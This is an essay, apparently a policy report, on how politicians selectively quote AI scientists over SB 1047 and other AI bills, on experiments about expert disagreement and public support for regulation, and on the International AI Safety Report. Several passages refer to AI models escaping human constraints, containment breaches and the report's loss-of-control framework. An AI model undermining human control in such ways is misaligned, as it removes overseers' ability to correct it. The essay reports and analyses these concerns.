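The council was considering bills to make companies disclose more about their AI tools, to require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and to give whistleblowers a share of any fines. Menin had proposed her package before the hearing, so the testimony can't have inspired it. The disclosure and whistleblower bills would be useful even if Coxon is wrong. Third-party approval is more demanding, because the approver would have to decide how much evidence of control is enough, a question Dwyer and Kokotajlo had just answered differently in front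 of the council.

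## Which scientists governments, firms and advocates choose to quote

A politician who quotes a scientist in a press release or speech chooses whom to quote and which words to use. The scientist can't object on the spot to being misunderstood, as a witness at a hearing can. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award but disagree about the risks of AI, so people on either side of an AI bill can find a prizewinner who agrees with them.

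Selective citation means quoting the eminent scientist who supports one's position while leaving out equally eminent ones who don't. Every word of the quotation can be accurate. Two tests help to separate it from honest reliance on an expert:

- **Omission:** did the person mention the contrary authority?
- **Timing:** did the scientist's advice come before the person took a position?

Neither test is decisive. A press release leaves out nearly everything, so an omission there means less than one in a long report. Mentioning an opponent isn't always a sign of fairness either. Constantin reported that Jensen Huang singled out Hinton to dismiss him. A politician can also seek early advice from someone whose answer she already knows.

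### Quotations about SB 1047

Nancy Pelosi came out against SB 1047 on 16 August 2024. In her statement, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, she referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, "viewed as California's top AI academic". She didn't mention Hinton or Bengio, who had written to the state's leaders in support of the bill nine days earlier. They work in Toronto and Montreal, so her description couldn't apply to them, but it could have applied to Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who signed the same letter.

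Pelosi's use of Li was otherwise fair. Li had worried about universities and small companies, and Pelosi wanted a law that would help "small entrepreneurs and academia", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Li's article appeared ten days before Pelosi's statement and could have influenced her, but Pelosi cited the objections of Zoe Lofgren and other House colleagues first. She described Li as "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'". CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce and an opponent of the bill, had used the same words on 7 August in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, though both may have taken them from somewhere else. Pelosi may also have had a political motive. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, noted that Wiener was interested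 in Pelosi's seat in Congress and might face her daughter in the race for it.

Wiener relied on the eminent scientists who supported him. When he introduced the bill in February 2024, his office described Hinton and Bengio as the two most highly cited researchers in machine learning and noted that both had won the Turing Award (*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*). It left out LeCun, who shared the award and belongs to the US National Academies and the French Académie des Sciences (World Economic Forum, *Yann LeCun*). After the veto, the office called Hinton and Bengio the "top two most cited AI researchers of all time" (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*) and named neither Li nor LeCun, although both had publicly opposed the bill by then.

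Hinton's endorsement is identical in both releases, although the legislature heavily amended the bill between them. Wiener was therefore using praise for one version to support another, though Hinton may well have approved of both.

Wiener does better on timing, because Bengio's advice appears to have come before the bill. In February, Bengio called the bill a major step towards "the requirements that I've recommended to legislators". Wiener's reasoning after the veto was weaker. He wrote that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, so it was absurd to imply that it lacked empirical evidence. This did not answer Newsom's request for evidence, because even brilliant people can write a bill without any.

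A year later, Senator Scott Wiener was citing different experts. His office presented SB 53 as putting into law the recommendations of "some of the world's leading AI experts", meaning the governor's working group, which Li helped to lead. This looks more like honest reliance on expert advice, because the group published its report before Wiener finished the bill, though he had wanted a safety law all along.

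The worst use of a source came from a coalition of eight groups, including the technology trade association NetChoice (2024). They told Newsom that the harms the bill was meant to prevent were "entirely theoretical" and quoted "the latest independent academic research" as concluding that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". Their footnote leads to ScienceDaily, a website that republishes press releases. The quoted conclusion comes from the opening sentence of a University of Bath press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024).

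Researchers at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt ran thousands of experiments testing language models on tasks that were new to them. They found that the models' memory, skill with language, and ability to pick up a task from a few examples could explain what the models did. They concluded that larger models would not unexpectedly acquire dangerous abilities such as planning.

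That conclusion doesn't support the coalition's point, which was about people misusing AI to make weapons. The researchers accepted that people could misuse the models, but their examples were fake news and fraud. The coalition also left out a warning from Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Her co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi acknowledged in the same release that some of the world's top AI researchers shared the fear. But he thought it "premature" to regulate on the basis of existential threats, so the coalition's conclusion was close to his.

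The study came out on 12 August, when the campaign against the bill was well under way, so it probably didn't cause the coalition's opposition. The groups also cited academics who opposed the bill, but they linked to a page by Context Fund, one of the eight signatories.

The Bath release described language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and as highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. The university repeated the release's main claim to policymakers in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025). The Riemann proof and the attack on Hugging Face have undermined the release's description, and anyone who cites the study now has to account for them.

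Quotations don't always show whom a politician listened to, because press releases rarely quote staff advisers. In their letter against SB 1047, Lofgren and Eshoo cited outside researchers but credited their conclusion "in no small part" to the House science committee's staff, many of them scientists and engineers.

### Britain and France

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the 2023 extinction statement a week before he hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, credited it to hundreds of leading experts, then added that "some experts think it will never happen at all". He named nobody on either side and gave the doubters only a clause, but Pelosi, Wiener and the NetChoice coalition did not mention their eminent opponents at all. Sunak could easily have named Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who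 responded to the speech that day by warning that extrapolation is "a very inexact process" (University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023)).

Sunak accepted the scientists' warning without adopting the remedy that some of them wanted. He promised not to "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. Instead he announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, a much weaker measure than placing the burden of proof on developers, as Bengio wanted. His government had announced its £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, before the extinction statement appeared, so the statement can't have prompted it.

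In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that Yoshua Bengio, whom he called a "Turing Prize Winner and 'godfather of AI'", would chair an international report on the science. He didn't name Hinton in either speech. The other scientist he quoted about AI was the physicist Stephen Hawking.

In September 2023 French Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne appointed LeCun to a 15-member committee on generative AI (Hôtel de Matignon, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth BORNE, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence*, 2023). Neither Hinton nor Bengio was a member, although Bengio was born in Paris and speaks French. At least five members held posts at companies, including Google, Meta and the French AI developer Mistral. The committee had six months to propose changes to national strategy.

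However, Borne had already decided that France should train more people, invest, regulate particular sectors and win a "battle for sovereignty" by mastering the technology. Extinction wasn't on her list, and she may have left Bengio out for that reason rather than because of his opinions. Still, a committee that included LeCun but not Bengio was unlikely to add it.

French governments also have a reason to like LeCun whether or not he is right about the danger, because he encourages countries that hope to build their own AI industries. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, he said that he had spoken with several governments that wanted sovereignty in AI, and added, "I believe they are right" (Maddyness).

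### The United States and China

The most powerful American opponents of regulation have lately made their case without scientists. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In September 2026 Trump and Mike Johnson cited competition with China, while Bernie Sanders, who wanted a ban on superintelligence, had Hinton brief senators. Supporters of restrictions may generally need scientists more, because they have to show a danger, while opponents can point to the drawbacks of restricting AI. But Pelosi and the NetChoice coalition both looked for academic support in 2024.

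Some state legislators now cite incidents involving AI models. In a 2026 release carried by Capitol Releases, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois wrote that the models' behaviour "should serve as a warning shot to us all". Opponents can't answer an incident just by quoting another Turing Award winner, but they can still dispute its cause.

In November 2026 Qiushi's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Its author, writing as Qing Yuan, thought that AI might develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. These are recognisably Hinton's and Bengio's concerns, but Qing named no scientist. The essay quotes only Xi Jinping and takes its statistics from the World Bank. Readers can't tell from it where the warning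 originated or that LeCun disputes it. Qiushi's shorter online version of 27 November repeats the warning and leaves out Xi as well.

Other Chinese state publications do cite scientists. In January 2026 the People's Daily published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement. In August 2025 an opinion article in the English-language China Daily introduced Hinton as a Nobel laureate and "godfather of AI" and reported his warning to a conference in China. The article praised China's plan for governing AI and called the American one irresponsible, although Hinton's fear of advanced AI is not an endorsement of either.

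The table applies both tests to the clearest cases.

| Who cited | Authority | Purpose | Equally eminent people left out | Did the advice come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelosi, August 2024 | Li | Oppose SB 1047 | Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Possibly |
| Wiener, February and September 2024 | Hinton and Bengio | Support SB 1047 | LeCun and, by September, Li | Yes, in Bengio's case |
| NetChoice coalition, August 2024 | The Bath and Darmstadt study | Oppose SB 1047 | Hinton and Bengio | Probably not |
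| Sunak, October 2023 | Signatories of the extinction statement | Test models before regulating | He mentioned doubters but named none | Not for the taskforce |
| Borne, September 2023 | LeCun, as a committee member | Revise French AI strategy | Hinton and Bengio | Yes, but after she had set the aims |
| Sanders, September 2026 | Hinton, with two other speakers | Win support for restricting AI | LeCun and Ng | No, he already planned a ban |
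| Qiushi, November 2026 | Xi Jinping | Call for international governance | All the scientists | Unknown |

### Godfathers and citation counts

A legislator can learn from a title such as "godfather of AI" that a scientist helped to create the field. That helps in choosing between Hinton and a stranger, but not between Hinton and LeCun. The title can also hide the disagreement. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (董静, 2026) ran under a headline about the "AI godfathers" speaking out one after another. It covers Hinton, Bengio and Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, but not LeCun, so a reader could easily think that the godfathers were unanimous. Yet Gomez blamed the summer's breaches on weak containment, which is close to LeCun's explanation.

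Citation counts, which look more objective, don't measure support for a scientist's views on extinction. Hinton and Bengio earned most of their citations for work on training neural networks. The result also depends on how many scientists are counted, since Wiener's "top two" agree with each other but the three Turing winners divide two to one.

Famous scientists also become sources for facts outside their field. A United Nations University article cites Hinton for the claim that only about 1% of the world's spending on AI research goes to safety. He may be right, but a study of research budgets would be better evidence than a claim by a Nobel laureate in physics.

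Politicians sometimes hear a scientist's name without the scientist's argument. In a record of the French Assemblée nationale, a speaker described LeCun's project as building world models based on large language models, although LeCun's main argument is that language models are the wrong foundation.

One remedy is to judge a quotation without the speaker's name and honours. Hinton's endorsement of SB 1047 is then just a claim that AI has advanced faster than anyone expected, that the risks are real and that the bill is sensible. Li's article is stronger by this test because she made specific objections, about liability and open-source models, that legislators could check. The letter Hinton signed with three other professors is also stronger, because they explained what the bill did and didn't require.

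### Research on how politicians use evidence

Political scientists noticed this behaviour long before AI. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Carol Weiss described politicians who use research as ammunition for positions they have already taken. She didn't consider this improper as long as they reported the findings accurately. By her standard, Pelosi did nothing wrong in citing Li, but the NetChoice coalition was wrong to stretch the study to cover deliberate misuse.

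In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), Christina Boswell distinguished between using experts to support a particular policy and using them to show that an organisation is competent to make decisions at all. Pelosi and Wiener used experts in the first way. Sunak's appointment of Bengio may have served both purposes, since he wanted Britain to lead on AI safety and a Turing Award winner made that ambition more credible.

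*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Martin Baekgaard and colleagues, 2019) describes survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted information that sometimes contradicted their views. The politicians tended to read it in line with what they already believed, and did so more strongly when they received more of it. The experiments didn't involve famous scientists or AI, but they give little reason to expect that a politician who dislikes Hinton's conclusion would change her mind after hearing from several more scientists who share it.

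Researchers can measure selective use of science on a large scale. Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang (2025), in *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, traced the scientific papers that American congressional committees and think tanks cited, and found that the two political sides drew on largely different research. It is unclear whether anyone has done a similar study of how politicians cite individual AI scientists. The cases above involve famous people and heated disputes, so they can't show how often politicians cite selectively. A proper count would need to cover every speech, hearing and bill analysis in a legislature over a fixed period, including those that name no scientist. It would also need to record when each politician first took a position, which is harder to find than the quotation.

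## Whether visible disagreement lowers support for regulation and trust in experts

People who answer Hinton's warning by quoting LeCun presumably expect the disagreement to weaken it, and Haas's theory of expert influence predicts that it will. In experiments on climate change, vaccines and other subjects, people who learned that scientists disagreed often became slightly less willing to accept the scientists' claims. It is less clear that they also lost trust in scientists or stopped supporting laws. No published experiment appears to have told participants about different levels of expert agreement on extinction risk from AI and then measured their support for regulation.

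*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) comes closest to testing this. In its two experiments, messages about scientific agreement led people to perceive more agreement, which made them more hopeful and more favourable towards AI. People with these attitudes also tended to support AI research more. But the messages were about AI's benefits, and the experiments didn't measure support for regulation or show people a disagreement about risk.

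### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign people to read Hinton's warning alone, LeCun's reassurance alone, both, or neither. If people who read both were less worried than people who read only Hinton's warning, LeCun's reassurance would have weakened the warning's effect.

That comparison wouldn't show why. Someone who hears 10% from one scientist and almost zero from another may settle on 5% without thinking less of either. Two more groups could separate the effect of the disagreement from the effect of the average. One would learn that ten scientists all put the risk at 10%, and the other that five say 20% and five say almost zero. The average is the same, so any difference between these groups would come from the disagreement. Another group could see the full spread of answers from a survey of AI researchers, which would show whether seeing two famous scientists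 disagree has a different effect from seeing an accurate picture of the field.

The researchers would then need to ask separately how likely people think a catastrophe is, whether they support particular measures such as audits or a pause, and how much they trust AI scientists, because the answers could change in different directions. Learning that the scientists disagree might make a person trust them less and want outside audits more.

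### Dissent and consensus on the environment

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied the share of experts said to agree in a debate about environmental policy, using levels such as 60%, 80% and 98%. Even modest dissent reduced support for the policy. Support was highest among people who were told nothing about the scientific debate, so Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that the public assumes almost all scientists agree unless told otherwise.

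If people think about AI in the same way, supporters of regulation would do best when nobody mentioned what scientists think, and even a large majority of worried scientists wouldn't help them much. But people may not assume that AI scientists agree. People who have already seen Hinton and LeCun contradict each other would learn less from another report of the disagreement.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) reports that stronger agreement in Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment increased policy support only among people who already trusted scientists. It reduced support among people with low trust, possibly because unanimity looked like collusion. People who suspect that AI scientists exaggerate the danger to benefit their employers might react the same way to a unanimous warning.

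Other researchers have instead tested the effect of telling people that scientists agree. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Beforehand, participants had estimated the figure at roughly 85% on average, about 12 points too low. That estimate is high but short of the near-unanimity that Aklin and Urpelainen thought people assumed. The participants were online volunteers, two thirds of them with university degrees, so they don't represent the 27 countries' populations.

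Geiger and colleagues found that the message corrected people's estimates of the agreement, slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, and had no direct effect on support for public action. They saw no sign of the backlash among distrustful people. The message corrected more misperceptions among people with low trust in climate scientists and among those on the political right.

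The table compares these results with one on disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that reports of disagreement among scientists made attitudes slightly less favourable. The measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The third column assumes that answers follow a bell curve, and the last gives the number of people per group an experiment would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

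| Effect | d | Share of the informed group beyond the other group's average | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus message on perceived agreement | 0.47 | 68% | 70 |
| Consensus message on belief in climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% | 1,600 to 4,400 |
| Consensus message on worry | 0.05 | 52% | 6,300 |
| Disagreement on attitudes | −0.12 | 55% | 1,100 |

If there were no effect, the third column would show 50%. An effect of 0.12 could decide a close referendum, but it is far too small to explain why a legislature rejects a bill.

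These figures also cast some doubt on Aklin and Urpelainen's result. If they divided their 1,000 respondents evenly among three levels of agreement and a group that heard nothing, each group had about 250 people. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.25 or more. Dissent may affect policy support more than it affects attitudes in general, but small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

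Some researchers think consensus affects policy support indirectly. In the "gateway belief model", learning that scientists agree changes people's own beliefs and worries, and those changes increase their support for action. *The Gateway Belief Model* reports an experiment with 6,301 Americans whose results fit this sequence. However, the researchers randomised only the message, so the evidence for the later steps is correlations between people's answers. The effect also shrank from one step to the next in Geiger's test, where the change in belief was at most about a fifth as large as the change in perceived agreement. If the change in support were in turn a fifth as large as the change in belief, the effect on support would be d = 0.02, and an experiment would need about 40,000 people in each group to detect it.

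A future consensus about AI might have even less effect if AI became a partisan issue first, and Trump's talk of a hoax could push it in that direction. Bolsen and Druckman (2016), in *Partisan Group Identity and Belief in Human-Caused Climate Change*, found that politicising the science undercut a consensus statement among nearly all partisans.

### Disagreement and other kinds of uncertainty

Scientists can be uncertain without disagreeing, as when they all accept an estimate with a wide margin of error or all admit that nobody has studied the question. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants to see whether disagreement affects people differently from other kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement had a negative effect in 17 of the 48 publications they covered, and never a positive one. Margins of error and probabilities had positive effects or none.

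That contrast suggests that Hinton harms his case less by admitting that his 10% is a guess than LeCun does by contradicting it. But Guo and colleagues found that margins of error and probabilities also had a slight negative effect (d = −0.15), at least as large as that of disagreement. Gustafson and Rice sorted results into positive, negative and null, a method that can miss a small effect spread over many small studies. Scientists therefore can't assume that giving a carefully stated range will do less harm than saying "experts disagree".

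Gustafson and Rice use "negative effect" to mean that people became less likely to believe a message, find it credible or follow its advice. In the case of AI, LeCun's dissent should therefore make people less worried if they already believe Hinton's warning, while Hinton's dissent should make them more worried if they already believe a company's assurance that its model is safe. An official who expects disagreement to calm the public assumes that the public was already alarmed.

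Experiments on nanotechnology may apply to AI better than those on climate change, because nanotechnology was also new and few people understood it. In an experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, Retzbach and Maier told people about both its benefits and its harms and found no effect on beliefs or trust. Binder and colleagues compared news of disagreement with news that gave margins of error. Among people who deferred to science, those who read about disagreement thought nanotechnology was riskier. This is a small piece of evidence that disagreement about a new technology can increase concern.

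Disagreement can also polarize people. In a vaccine experiment in the same review, people who already supported vaccines became more supportive after reading that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety, while opponents became more opposed. An average over the whole sample would hide most of that change. The effects also varied by subject in Gustafson and Rice's own tests, where disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but none for labels on genetically modified food or for machinery hazards.

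Nearly all this evidence concerns belief and attitudes. The results on trust conflict. Guo and colleagues found that disagreement had no overall effect on how credible people thought a message or its source was. Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart found that disagreement reduced trust in scientists and in the scientific method, according to The Badger Herald, a student newspaper at the University of Wisconsin. Chinn and Hart also tested incivility, which made people pay less attention to research and accept less of it. A calm exchange between Hinton and LeCun might therefore do less damage to both scientists than an uncivil one.

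Gustafson and Rice excluded experiments that presented uncertainty across several messages. Yet most people read Hinton's views in one article and LeCun's in another, weeks apart, and many will see only one of the two. Experiments that put both sides on one page probably make the disagreement more noticeable than it is in ordinary life.

### False balance in news reports

False balance means giving two sides equal room when the evidence or the experts are mostly on one side. Gustafson and Rice's review describes experiments by Graham Dixon and colleagues on the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Articles that presented the claim as an open question made readers doubt vaccine safety and think that scientists were divided. Clarke and colleagues found a partial remedy. When an article mentioned the doubts but also explained where most of the evidence lay, readers thought scientists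 were more certain and less divided.

Journalists can't apply that remedy directly to AI, because scientists have no consensus about the risk of extinction. A report that quotes Hinton and LeCun at equal length can mislead by leaving out the many researchers whose estimates lie between theirs, though it isn't false in the way the vaccine stories were. A reporter could add a sentence describing the distribution of researchers' estimates, but nobody seems to have tested whether this would change what readers believe about AI or want from the government.

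### What warnings about AI change

Most experiments on AI show people a warning without a rebuttal. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI escaping control or causing a catastrophe. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and some read nothing.

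The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Even after reading the headlines, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

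Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, as critics such as Lofgren fear. They found no consistent sign of it. In the second study, the headlines seemed to lower ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the third. But the experiments tested the public, and Lofgren's worry was about governments.

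Believing more strongly in the danger doesn't necessarily make people more supportive of policy. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. People who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but their support for measures such as retraining workers didn't meaningfully change. Hinton and LeCun also disagree about dates, and the experiment suggests that persuading the public of either timetable might not change what people want from the government.

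Public support for regulation may depend more on believing that regulation can work than on believing that AI is dangerous. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear was important for making people see AI as risky, but showing that regulation could work seemed even more important for winning support for it. If so, Hinton's remark that a kill switch won't work in the long run could reduce public support for Senator Kennedy's bill more than LeCun's doubts about the danger.

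Extinction also seems to be a poor subject for campaigns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. Legislators may therefore hear little from voters about extinction even if most voters believe the warnings.

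### Two audiences

Two public events come closer to showing how people respond when they hear both a warning and an objection to it. In June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two thirds of the audience thought it did at the start. By the end only 3% had changed their opinions, according to The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023), and the sceptics gained slightly. The 3% is probably a net figure, so more people may have switched in both directions.

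In March 2026, Nate Soares summarised the argument of his book at Harvard in 13 minutes, then answered a moderator's questions for 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. The median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges, and 61% of them chose the same range both times.

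Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Participants also became more confident in their answers, and the share who wanted AI risk to be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

Comparing the two events can't show whether LeCun's presence kept the Toronto audience from shifting as the Harvard audience did. The Toronto audience voted yes or no, which can't record one person's move from 50% to 70%. Neither event had a control group, and people at Harvard may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The Harvard moderator raised objections, but an eminent sceptic would have argued for them and answered Soares's replies.

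### Polls of the public and of local officials

Opinion polls show that concern about AI can be widespread even while scientists disagree publicly. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, taken after the extinction statement and the Toronto debate, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares cite this poll and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. Nobody can tell whether the dispute lowered the 70% figure, because we don't know how voters would have answered if the scientists had agreed.

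More recent polls ask about other things. In a survey covered by TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, most Americans wanted slower progress, and 64% thought AI wouldn't benefit everybody. Their worries included jobs, misinformation and privacy. A Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults and 1,000 AI experts found the experts far more optimistic about what AI will do for people, as Pew's Eileen Yam discussed with Robert Wiblin. Much of the public has evidently formed its view of AI without following the experts. Poll results on the subject depend heavily on the questions asked, according to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*

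Local US politicians became more supportive of AI regulation just as the dispute became prominent. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

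ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and is the more obvious cause of the increase. The survey shows that officials can come to favour regulation while scientists argue in public, but it can't show that the disagreement is harmless, because it may have slowed the increase. The officials favoured fairly ordinary measures, such as stricter data privacy (80%) and rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%). The two parties agreed more about AI's likely effects than about what to do. Just over half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which should make them more dependent on experts.

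### How officials respond to research

Experiments on other subjects suggest that policymakers listen to evidence. Nathan Lee reported in 2022 that state and local policymakers across the US moved towards established expert findings on three policy questions, whether or not the findings suited their party. Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and reported in 2021 that telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The mayors were also willing to pay for research results and valued larger studies more.

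These results are encouraging for experts who agree. Lee gave policymakers established findings, and Brazilian mayors weren't hearing from eminent scientists that reminder letters don't work. Letters are also cheap, and a mayor who finds them useless can stop sending them. The studies therefore show how much influence experts can have under good conditions, but not how much of it AI scientists may lose by disagreeing.

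Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how people handle uncertain results. Working with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, they showed participants evaluations of development programmes. Policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their expectations, although they knew the programmes less well. Participants changed their minds more when the results were good news and paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise an estimate is.

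A minister with the same habits might remember Hinton's 10% estimate and forget how unsure he is of it. She might also find LeCun easier to believe if she hears "AI won't escape control" as good news. Both are guesses. Good news in the experiment meant that a programme worked better than expected, and the uncertainty came from a confidence interval rather than disagreement between experts.

The one large experiment on legislators and AI measured attention. Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that they emailed about 7,300 American state legislators an invitation to a webinar in late 2021. Some emails offered expert information about AI, others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, and a control group received only background on the organisation. Expert information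 increased clicks and webinar registrations by 28% over the control emails, and stories increased them by 34%, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better.

Clicks don't show how someone would vote, and none of the emails mentioned disagreement. But the result fits how members of Congress reacted to Coxon's resignation. If a story gets as much attention as an expert does, opponents can't cancel its effect just by finding another expert.

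Running the missing experiment with officials would be difficult. A survey the size of Hatz's, split into two groups, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.25 or larger. Detecting the 0.12 effect that Guo and colleagues found would take about 2,200 officials, nearly a third of all US state legislators.

Many legislators may never weigh the scientists' arguments. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that when a member of Congress joins a new committee mid-term, colleagues who usually sponsor bills with that member start voting with them more often on the committee's subjects, apparently because they now consider the member well informed. On an AI bill, a few committee members might hear both Hinton and LeCun, while other legislators hear only how those members plan to vote.

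## Scientific assessments meant to bridge the disagreement

Legislators who can't follow Hinton's and LeCun's arguments, or never hear them both, could turn to a scientific assessment, in which a commissioned panel states what the research shows, how sure its members are and where they disagree. Governments have set up two large assessments of AI since 2023. Bengio, who is a party to the dispute, chairs one and co-chairs the other.

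### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Countries at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support an international report on the science of AI safety. The British government runs its secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Seventy-five experts wrote the interim version, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, had 96 contributors. More than 100 people worked on the newest, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February. Two short updates appeared between the 2025 and 2026 editions because a yearly report was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

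Independent researchers write the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then companies, civil-society organisations, senior advisers and a panel of government nominees review the whole text. The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government can veto a sentence. The writers do not recommend policies.

Neither LeCun nor Ng is among the named contributors to any edition. Meta reviewed the 2025 edition while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, but it isn't clear that he was involved. Other sceptics did take part. Narayanan advised on all three editions, and Kapoor helped write the last two. Thomas Dietterich, the critic of AI Impacts' survey, also advised on all three. On the worried side, Russell advised on every edition and Hinton joined in 2025. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who had argued in print about "evidence-based" AI policy, wrote for all three. The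 named contributors therefore included people who distrust forecasts of extinction, but not LeCun, the best-known scientist who thinks today's AI lacks the abilities a takeover would need.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the next edition, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. The report marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, which helps readers see how much of the evidence the industry produced about itself.

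### How the report records dissent

Only the interim report has a section called "Differing views", where government nominees could ask to have a remaining disagreement noted. One nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, did so. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on human rights and on AI's effects on education and democracy. He recorded no objection to the passages on loss of control. Because the option was for nominees, an adviser such as Narayanan apparently had no equivalent place to dissent.

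In 2025 the contributors still wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they had dropped the separate section. The introductory pages of the 2026 edition omit that sentence too. Perhaps nobody asked to record a dissent, but an outsider can't tell. That is a weakness in a report that officials may take as the view of a whole field.

### Loss of control in three editions

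The International AI Safety Report breaks the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun into smaller questions, though it can't make them agree. It defines loss of control and separates what AI can do now from what it might do later. For loss of control to occur, an AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The 2025 edition also makes a conditional statement that both camps might accept. It says AI probably won't gain the necessary abilities within several years unless it advances extremely rapidly, in which case nobody can rule it out.

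| Edition | Meaning of loss of control | Experts' views of its likelihood | Main reason they disagree | Current AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
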